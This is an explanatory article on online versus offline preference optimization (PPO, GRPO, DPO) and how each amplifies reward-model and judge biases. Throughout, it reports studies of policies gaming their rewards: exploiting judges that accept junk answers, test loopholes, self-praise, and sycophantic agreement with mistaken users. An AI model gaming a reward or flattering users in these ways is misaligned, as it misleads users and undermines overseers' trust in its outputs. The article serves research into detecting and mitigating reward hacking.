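# Online versus Offline Preference Optimization: Which Amplifies Judge Biases More?

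## What are online and offline preference optimization, and what counts as amplifying a judge's bias?

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses. It normally follows pretraining on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations. A judge picks one of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the chosen one more probable. Offline preference optimization uses a fixed set of comparisons collected before training starts. In online preference optimization, the model being trained, called the policy, keeps producing new responses for the judge to score.

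The judge is often a model, either a reward model, which is a network fitted to past comparisons that gives each response a score, or a general-purpose language model prompted to pick the better response. Both kinds have systematic biases, such as a tendency to favour long answers even when the extra length adds nothing. A policy trained on their judgments can learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. Whether online or offline training amplifies such biases more depends partly on the algorithms and partly on what one measures.

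### From pairs to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. To turn such pairs into a score, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden reward $r$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

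Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A one-point lead in reward gives a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves these chances unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between rewards.

Developers fit a reward model by choosing the rewards that make the observed verdicts most probable, which means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. If labellers pick the version with bullet points in 73% of pairs that are otherwise equally good, the best-fitting reward includes a one-point bonus for bullet points. The loss does not distinguish this bonus from one for accuracy.

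The next step is to train the policy towards high reward without letting it wander too far. The usual objective, averaged over prompts, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy's, and the coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

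Text is made of discrete words, so one cannot differentiate the reward directly with respect to the policy's parameters. The standard solution is reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts from the score β times the log ratio of the policy's to the reference policy's probability of that response. A value model predicts the expected score. Training raises the probability of responses that score above the prediction and lowers the probability of those that score below it, and a clipping rule limits how much any single update can change the policy. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this requires four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model.

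Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value model. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. If three responses score 2, 3 and 7, the average is 4, so training makes the first two less probable and the third more probable. Some versions also rescale these differences.

### How DPO removes the reinforcement learning

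Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same penalized objective. For any reward, the policy that maximizes it has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over all possible responses, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

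$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss on preference pairs that contains the policy and no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

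This is an ordinary classification loss for telling the winner from the loser. The quantity $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, the score that the policy assigns to a response by making it more or less probable than the reference policy did. With β = 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the implicit rewards differ by about 0.14, and the policy, read as a classifier, gives the winner a 53% chance of being the preferred response. For that chance to reach 73%, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's must grow by a factor of about 22,000. This is less extreme than it sounds, because each probability is a product over all the words of a response. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still puts in the wrong order.

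DPO belongs to a family of methods that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) call direct alignment algorithms in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They write the family as one loss with an interchangeable outer function applied to the difference in implicit rewards. That function is the log-sigmoid for DPO, a squared distance from a fixed margin for IPO, and a hinge for SLiC.

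In theory, DPO and PPO have the same optimal policy, but they train on different data. PPO uses the reward model to score responses sampled from the current policy, while DPO in its original form trains only on a fixed set of preference pairs.

### Three choices inside "online versus offline"

The terms "online" and "offline" each combine three decisions that one can make separately: who writes the responses, when the judge labels them, and whether the policy learns from those labels directly or through a fitted reward model.

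It matters which model wrote the responses because a model can assign low probability to another model's text. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the language model GPT-2 Large assigned far lower probability to continuations written by another model, PaLM 2-S, than to its own continuations of the same texts. They call a response on-policy only if the current version of the policy wrote it. By that definition, even pairs written by the reference policy become off-policy after the first update.

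Training can also fall between offline and online. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. DPO is fully online if that model is refreshed at every step and offline if it is never refreshed, and the paper also tests intervals of 5, 10 and 100 steps. Online methods are not always on-policy, as *BPO* (2024) points out. A method that trains on responses from intermediate versions of the policy counts as online, but it is on-policy only if it consistently uses the current version. Even PPO often makes several updates on one batch of responses, so some updates use responses from a slightly older version of the policy.

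The original DPO recipe has no reward model, classical PPO always has one, and online DPO can be trained with or without one. Guo and colleagues sampled two responses from the current policy at each step and asked a large language model to choose between them, with no reward model. They also trained a version of online DPO on the scores of a fitted reward model, and it won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the version trained on the language model's direct choices. Both versions used the same sampling and loss, so using a reward model has effects of its own. However, another language model judged those comparisons, and direct feedback tended to produce longer answers, which such judges often prefer.

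| Method | Who wrote the responses | When the judge labels them | Fitted reward model in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The current policy, or one a few updates old | Throughout training | Yes, in the classical pipeline |
| GRPO | The current policy, in groups | Throughout training | Yes, unless an automatic checker scores the answers |
| Online DPO | The current policy, in pairs | Throughout training | Optional |
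| Iterative DPO | The policy as it stood when the round began | Between rounds | Optional, though common |
| One-shot DPO | The reference policy or other models | Once, before training | Optional |

Papers use "online", "offline" and "on-policy" differently. Guo and colleagues count iterative DPO as online and on-policy, although within each round the model keeps changing while the responses stay fixed, as in one-shot DPO. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes one run both as offline DPO and as training "in an on-policy manner". The starting model wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst response to each prompt. Under the stricter definitions, that run is offline, is on-policy only at its first step, and depends entirely on a reward model.

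### Where a judge's errors come from

Three biases recur in the literature: preferences for length, for formatting such as bullet points and bold type, and for agreement with the user. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured all three by rewriting responses to increase one feature while keeping the rest as constant as possible. For example, one version gives the benefits of exercise in a sentence, and the other gives the same benefits as a numbered list. The models tested preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%. Language models acting as judges picked the version that flattered the user in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while human raters picked it in about half.

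A judge bias is a systematic preference for a feature that does not make the response better, so a strong preference is not necessarily a bias. Humans also liked the structured versions, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. Whether favoring a list is a bias therefore has to be decided case by case. Favoring agreement is easier to identify as a bias when the user is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) built prompts in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

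Such a tilt can enter in two ways. One is through the labels, if the people or models who compared the responses favoured the feature. In a sample of 2,500 human-labelled training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. Any method that trains on those labels learns that preference, either through a reward model or directly through the DPO loss.

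The bias may also come from fitting the reward model, which is an approximation and can favor features that its labels never rewarded. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair containing bold text from a training set and fitted a reward model to the rest. On 200 test pairs identical except for the bold type, the model still scored the bold version higher 57.5% of the time, a modest effect roughly two standard errors above 50%. Bharadwaj and colleagues report a larger gap. Across their five features, the feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and at +0.36 with those of a reward model. However, the human preferences came from new raters judging the rewritten pairs, not from the annotators who had labelled the reward model's training data, so part of the gap may reflect biased labels rather than poor fitting.

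Shapira and colleagues give an inequality that keeps the two errors apart. Consider pairs in which one response agrees with a mistaken user and the other corrects the mistake. Let $B$ be the labellers' average log-odds of preferring agreement, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average gap between the labellers' true preference probabilities and those the fitted model predicts. If all these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, then

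$$\text{average reward for agreeing} - \text{average reward for correcting} \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Suppose the model's predictions are off by five percentage points on average and every probability lies between 20% and 80%. The correction term is then 0.05/0.16, or about 0.31. If labellers prefer agreement in more than about 58% of such pairs, uniformly across pairs, the fitted reward must also favour agreement. Below that, fitting error could have created or hidden a preference for agreement. The result assumes unlimited data, so a real reward model can have other errors too.

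Online and offline training can be exposed to different errors even when both start from the same labels. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) used the classical arrangement, in which both regimes draw on one set of labelled pairs. The offline policy trained on the pairs directly. For the online policy, the researchers first fitted a preference model to the same pairs, then used it to judge new responses. A systematic bias in the labels would have reached both policies, but the preference model's own mistakes could reach only the online one. Those mistakes also became more frequent during training, as the policy drifted away from the text used to train the preference model.

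Offline training can also inherit a reward model's fitting errors, and online training can avoid them. When a reward model ranks the responses for one-shot DPO, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues and Lanchantin and colleagues, its errors are already in the offline labels. When a prompted language model judges for online DPO, there is no fitted reward model. Offline training without a reward model still involves approximation, because DPO and IPO fit an implicit reward, and that fit can be poor. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the offline policies, used as classifiers, peaked at about 70% accuracy on the training pairs, while the separate preference models reached 70–90%.

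### What counts as amplification

The bias rate of a policy is the share of its responses that show the feature the judge wrongly favours. Training amplifies the bias if it raises that rate above the starting policy's. Shapira and colleagues apply this definition to agreement with the user, counting only prompts where the user is wrong. They derive an exact expression for the increase, which includes a term for optimization strength. Length is not a yes-or-no feature, so researchers usually report the average number of words or tokens instead.

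Amplification must be measured against the starting policy. Zhang and colleagues began from Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already used bold type and lists very often, so a high rate after training would have shown little by itself, but they reported a further rise. A high starting rate also limits the possible increase, since a policy that uses lists in 90% of its answers can gain at most ten percentage points.

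A higher bias rate does not necessarily mean worse responses. Guo and colleagues' online DPO policies produced significantly longer answers than the alternatives, but human raters also preferred their answers to others of similar length. The judge may have pushed the policy towards both padding and better content. Bias rate and true quality therefore need to be measured separately, and quality needs to be scored by an evaluator that does not share the judge's bias.

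Comparing two methods is also difficult because the policies they train keep changing, and one has to decide where to stop each run. Suppose a starting policy uses lists in 20% of its responses, and the judge wrongly favours lists. Each training step uses 20 pairs. The online run needs new labels at every step, while the offline run goes through a fixed set of 20,000 pairs twice.

| Checkpoint | Training steps | Labels used | KL divergence | Proxy reward (judge's score) | Bias rate |
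|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Online, early | 500 | 10,000 | 4 | 1.0 | 28% |
| Online, middle | 1,000 | 20,000 | 10 | 1.8 | 40% |
| Online, late | 2,000 | 40,000 | 25 | 2.6 | 60% |
| Offline, end | 2,000 | 20,000 | 25 | 1.0 | 45% |

Both methods amplify the bias. The online run looks worse at equal training steps, with 60% against 45% for the offline run, and it also looks worse at equal KL divergence. The offline run looks worse at equal numbers of labels, with 45% against 40%, and is worse at equal gains in the judge's score, with 45% against 28%. All of these comparisons are valid, and which one matters depends on the developer's concerns. For example, a developer with a fixed labelling budget would compare the runs at equal numbers of labels, while one worried about how far a model has moved from a well-tested starting point would compare them at equal KL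 divergence.

Even "labels" is ambiguous, because a query to a human costs money and a query to a reward model costs almost nothing. Tang and colleagues used the same original labels for online and offline training, but online training also queried the fitted model at every step. They compared policies at equal KL divergence, following Gao, Schulman and Hilton, and deliberately did not account for compute. Lanchantin and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest length-normalized reward from each run, which by design penalizes one of the biases at issue. Zhang and colleagues used the same reward model for DPO and PPO, but ran DPO for two passes with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and PPO for one pass with an initial coefficient of 0.01, so a difference in bias rate could come from PPO's looser penalty as easily as from online sampling.

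## How does online training find and reinforce a judge's errors?

Online training forms a feedback loop because each update changes the responses that the judge scores next. Suppose the judge gives extra credit to responses that contain self-praise, such as a closing claim that the answer meets every requirement. A few responses in the first batch happen to include it and score higher than others of the same quality. The update then makes self-praise slightly more common, so the next batch contains more of it for the judge to reward. Random variation among the policy's own responses is enough for training to find the flaw, even if the policy has no prior information about it.

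### How the evidence grows

A comparison reveals the judge's liking for a feature only if one response has the feature and the other lacks it. If a share $p$ of the policy's responses has it, two responses drawn at random differ with probability

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

The table shows this calculation for a judge that adds one point to the reward when a response has the feature, so the response with the feature wins 73% of otherwise equal pairs.

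| Share of responses with the feature | Pairs that differ on it, per 1,000 | Wins minus losses for the feature, per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 44 |
| 20% | 320 | 148 |
| 50% | 500 | 231 |
| 80% | 320 | 148 |
| 95% | 95 | 44 |

An online run moves down the table as it trains. At the start, only 9.5% of pairs provide any evidence about the bias. Once half of the responses have the feature, 50% of pairs do, and the net push towards the feature is more than five times as strong, although the judge has not changed. After that, pairs that differ in the feature become less common again, so the feature's share tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. GRPO compares responses in groups instead of pairs, with a similar result. A group of eight includes responses both with and without the feature 34% of the time when $p$ is 5%, and 99% of the time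 when $p$ is 50%.

In a fixed dataset written by the starting policy, 9.5% of pairs differ on the feature, as in the first row, and further training only repeats them. Those pairs can still teach the bias, but they include no judgments of responses that the policy starts to write later. The percentage also depends on who wrote the data. If one model uses the feature in 5% of its responses and another in 60%, then 59% of pairs with one response from each model differ on it, and an offline run begins with more evidence of the bias than an online run would.

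The factor $p(1-p)$ also appears in an exact expression for the change in the feature's share. Let $\omega$ be the ratio of a response's probability after an update to its probability before. Then

$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar\omega_{\text{with}} - \bar\omega_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over responses with and without the feature. This is the yes-or-no case of a more general result that Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive for reinforcement learning: the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and $\omega$. Biologists know it as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. It accounts for a change after the fact and does not forecast one, since $\omega$ is known only once the update has happened.

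The equation does not explain why the update favoured responses with the feature. A biased judge can cause this by rewarding the feature, but it can also happen when the feature merely correlates with good answers. Soubki and colleagues demonstrated the effect of correlation by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions, they had almost no effect at the end of training. A bias rate can therefore rise even when the judge does not have the bias, so isolating the judge's contribution requires a control run with a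 cleaner judge.

One of the rewards used to train ChatGPT models unintentionally favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) compares outputs from reinforcement learning that contained these words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward, which was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The Nerdy mode accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit also spread to other modes. This can happen because all of a model's responses depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one response more likely can do the same for similar responses to other prompts.

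### A judge cannot reward what the policy never writes

If $p$ is zero, the change in $p$ is zero, however large a bonus the judge would give. A language model assigns almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice reinforcement depends on whether a flaw turns up often enough during a run. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested this with judges that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. These judges sometimes accept junk as correct, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

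Lyu and colleagues define a junk pattern's exposure as the policy's propensity to write it times the judge's false-positive rate, the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the 256 responses in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded junk answers per step at the start of training. One judge accepted "Thought process:" more often than the lone brace (on 86% of problems against 69%), but the starting policy wrote the brace more often (in 2.5% of responses against 0.7%). The brace therefore had 4.3 expected rewarded responses per step against 1.5 for "Thought process:", and the policy exploited the brace first.

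The main experiment comprised 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A hidden checker identified wrong answers, and a pattern counted as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. Choosing the pattern with the highest false-positive rate would have been correct in only 6 of those runs, and choosing the one with the highest propensity in only 2. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. This is what one would expect if exploitation begins after a pattern has collected a certain number of rewards, and the exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 by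 that point.

These runs do not show that a policy would find the junk patterns on its own. The base policy produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, their exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than for any pattern the policies exploited first. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples containing them, at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% per pattern, which together replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. They also trained without a KL penalty. Three control runs without planted patterns, against the most vulnerable judge, showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In six more runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, and exposure again correctly predicted which one the policy would exploit first every time.

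The evidence thus supports a claim about which flaw comes first among those the policy already produces. Almost any chat model already produces long answers, lists and agreement with the user, so online training does not have to discover them. Rarity protected the control runs, but it offers little protection against these flaws.

Propensity and the judge's errors do not alone determine when exploitation becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes in the tests, and recorded when at least half of the responses exploited a loophole. Policies that did so more often before training did not always reach that point sooner. The order of the training problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate all affected the timing, which also varied by chance between runs of the same recipe.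 Moving from easy problems to hard ones made exploitation worse. The finding is compatible with that of Lyu and colleagues because they ranked patterns within a run, where the recipe is the same for all of them, while *SimHack* compared different policies and recipes. Its loopholes were flaws in test code, however, and exploitation of a judge's preference for a style may develop differently.

### Hard prompts and later takeovers

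Exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs occurred only on hard problems, which the base policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The judges accepted junk 14.7% of the time both on these and on easy problems, which the policy had solved five to seven times, so the difference must come from how much an accepted answer is worth.

Their version of GRPO divides each response's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the judge gives a reward of 1 to a share $q$ of a group of eight responses and 0 to the rest, each accepted response receives an advantage of

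$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Training reinforces a judge's errors most where the policy has few honest ways to earn a reward, because an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when fewer others in its group are accepted. In a group of eight, a junk answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. In the first ten steps of training, accepted junk on hard problems carried about 2.6 times the advantage that it carried on easy ones. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because the mix of sources also differed between hard and easy problems.

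Relative reward also explains why a later pattern sometimes replaces the first one the policy exploits. A pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the average response in its group. Early in training that average is low, and the most frequent pattern can accumulate reward fastest. Once that pattern fills most of each group, the average approaches its acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still spread. Six of the runs had a later exploit, and in each of them the judge accepted it more often than the first. In the example above, "Thought process:" began to spread rapidly ten steps after the brace and had replaced it by the end of the run. In another run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the policy's responses by the time it could have spread, and the first pattern remained.

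Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) reproduces this sequence in a policy with three actions. The update to each action's score is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage, so if two actions are equally rewarded, the one that starts more common increases its lead. The post also considers an honest method that succeeds on 80% of tasks and a hack that always gets the reward. If the hack starts rare, the policy learns the honest method first and moves to the hack later, when there is little other reward left to gain. A short run can therefore look safe even if a longer run would exploit the same judge.

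Blocking one flaw did not help much either. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first, the policy exploited another one instead, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

### Biases of known size

Rewarding a junk answer is an extreme error, because the response has no merit. Judges of open-ended writing more often give a small bonus to responses that may also be good. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built such bonuses into a judge. One language model scored each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second model added 0.5 to the score if the response had a chosen feature. The rubric score stood in for true quality, and on a sample checked by hand it differed from human scores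 by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on two sets of prompts: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. On each set the researchers tried four features, namely certain words, a rigid format, warm closing phrases and self-praise. The policy exploited six of the eight combinations:

| Prompts | Favoured feature | Training step at which exploitation set in |
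|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing phrases | Never |
| HealthBench | Rigid format | Never |

The same policy began using warm closings within 68 steps on medical questions but never did so on instruction-following prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited features were too rare on those prompts for the policy to find in the time available. That would fit the idea of exposure, since medical advice more naturally ends with a reassuring line, but only longer runs could confirm it.

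When an exploited feature took off was related to its association with response quality. In the first 60 steps, self-praise was less common in responses with good rubric scores than in those with poor ones, and it took off last. The three features that were about equally common in both took off by step 116. The Price equation suggests that as the policy learns to give better answers, a feature that accompanies poor answers becomes less common, and the judge's bonus has to overcome that decline. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly.

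The size of the bonus also affected the onset. For the favoured words in medical answers, the onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0. But bonus size made almost no difference to how fast the rigid format spread afterwards. Its share of responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. Qwen3-4B produced that format in only 66% of attempts even when the prompt asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. So the policy's own ability can limit exploitation, and a stronger policy might exploit the same judge faster.

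The effect on quality varied more than the spread of the features might suggest. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8, and training without any bonus raised this to 47.4. Policies trained with bonuses for certain words and for warm closings improved less, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, while a bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, all three policies that had exploited a bonus on VerInstruct scored between 23.7 and 27.3, below the starting model's 31.7.

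### A case of modest amplification

Online training can also reinforce a judge's errors slowly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied whether judges that reward pleasant-sounding values teach a policy to agree with users when it should correct them. From 3,602 values, they picked 20, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, using a procedure designed to find the values most likely to favour sycophantic responses. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasizing the value and one emphasizing its opposite. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The one for social harmony gave credit for avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

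The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the policies agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test responses under the rubrics that emphasized the values, and in 36.93% under the opposite rubrics. The overall difference was 2.95 percentage points. It was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. This difference overstates the effect of a biased judge because it compares two judges with opposite rubrics. Under a neutral judge, the rate was 37.89%, so emphasizing the values added only about two points. Twenty values chosen at random gave differences in both directions, so the result applies to rubrics selected for this problem, not to value-based rubrics in general.

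The effect may have been small because agreement was only one part of what the rubrics rewarded, so its link to the score was weak. Rarity cannot explain it, since the policy agreed inappropriately in more than a third of its test responses even under the neutral judge. Training may also have stopped too early to show the full effect, because the difference was still widening at step 1,000, after growing from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500.

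Other online runs have produced much larger shifts. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on a reward model fitted to human preferences. The rate at which the policy gave up correct answers when users disagreed rose from 36.2% to 71.8%, while its helpfulness score rose from 41.3 to 77.4. In a separate test of length bias, average response length grew from 148 to 346 tokens. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a different algorithm, judge, policy and sycophancy test, so the gap between their two-point shift and this 36-point shift cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

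## What can offline training learn from a biased judge's fixed labels?

In offline training, the judge gives all its verdicts before the policy changes, so no feedback loop can form between them. Suppose a judge always picks the response that contains a certain nonsense phrase, and the starting policy writes that phrase once in 100,000 responses. A dataset of 60,000 pairs holds 120,000 responses, so the phrase will appear in about one pair, and there is a 30% chance that it appears in none. An online run could learn to produce the phrase more often and have the judge reward it each time, but an offline run can only train on the same pair again. The judge also never scores any new kind of nonsense that the offline policy starts to write later.

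According to this argument, an offline policy can exploit only the judge's flaws that appear in its labelled pairs. This protects against rare flaws, but only weakly against biases towards length, formatting and agreement, because the responses in ordinary pairs often differ in these features. The policy can also apply what it learns from the pairs to responses unlike any in the dataset.

### Going further than the data

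DPO tends to learn a general direction, such as "longer", and not a list of approved answers. Suppose the reference policy's responses average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50 and a roughly normal distribution. The judge's labels imply one extra point of reward per 100 words. If the policy learns exactly this reward with β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy implies that the average length rises by

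$$\frac{\text{reward per word} \times \text{variance}}{\beta} = \frac{0.01 \times 2{,}500}{0.1} = 250 \text{ words}$$

The new average is 450 words. Only about one in 3.5 million responses from the reference policy would be that long, so the dataset almost certainly contains none. Rafailov and colleagues found in their 2024 paper on overoptimization that real DPO policies do extrapolate along length.

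Online training on the same linear reward would have the same optimum. However, the judge would score 300-word and 400-word responses during training, and these scores could correct the extrapolation or reinforce it. If the judge's preference for length weakened after 300 words, the online policy would stop gaining from extra padding, whereas offline training would have no data showing the change. If the preference grew stronger instead, the online policy would pad even more.

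Binary labels can make a policy learn a judge's weak preferences too strongly. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) points out that DPO keeps raising the policy's estimated probability that the winner is better toward 100%, even if the judge put it at 55%. When two answers are equally good, a judge's slight preference for bullet points is enough to decide the winner, and the resulting label is the same as one based on a large difference in quality. The paper multiplies the difference in implicit rewards by $2\hat p - 1$, where $\hat p$ is the judge's estimated probability that the winner is better. The factor is 0.1 for a 55% preference and 0.9 for a 95% preference. This reduces the effect of weak biases, but labels that the judge gets wrong with high confidence still receive nearly full weight.

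### Responses that no label constrains

Extrapolation along length at least starts from something the judge preferred. The DPO loss also allows the policy to move towards responses about which the labels contain no information at all. To prove this, Rafailov and colleagues write each labelled pair as a vector $q_i$ with one entry for every possible combination of prompt and response. The entry is +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 everywhere else. If $v$ lists the values of $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the same order, the loss becomes

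$$\sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^\top v\big)$$

where $g$ is the outer function that distinguishes DPO, IPO and SLiC. Stacking the vectors gives a matrix $Q$ with one row per pair and one column per possible prompt and response. It has vastly more columns than rows, so there are many changes $u$ for which $Qu = 0$, and adding any of them to $v$ leaves the loss unchanged. For example, one can lower the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same amount. Since probabilities must add up to one, other responses become more probable, but the loss does not determine which ones.

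Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset contains two contradictory labels: $y_1$ beats $y_2$ once, and $y_2$ beats $y_1$ once. If $d$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss is smallest at $d = 0$, where it equals about 1.39. If the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, every policy that also does so reaches this minimum, including those with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for the three responses. The policy (0, 0, 1) reaches it as a limit of such policies, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The quality of the third response has no effect on the loss, since no comparison included it.

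DPO can learn to favor a response that the judge never labeled, even when the labels don't contradict each other. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reference policy assigns $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and $y_3$ a probability of zero, and the only label prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. DPO can minimize its loss with the probabilities (0.1, 0, 0.9), because any policy that gives $y_1$ some probability and $y_2$ none does so. PPO cannot reach this policy, because its KL penalty would be infinite.

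Real language models give almost no text a probability of exactly zero, so the contrast is less absolute in practice. With a reference probability of one in a million for $y_3$ and β = 0.1, PPO's optimum would have the same 9-to-1 ratio between $y_3$ and $y_1$ if the reward model mistakenly scored $y_3$ about 1.5 points higher than $y_1$. DPO can reach that ratio without this scoring error.

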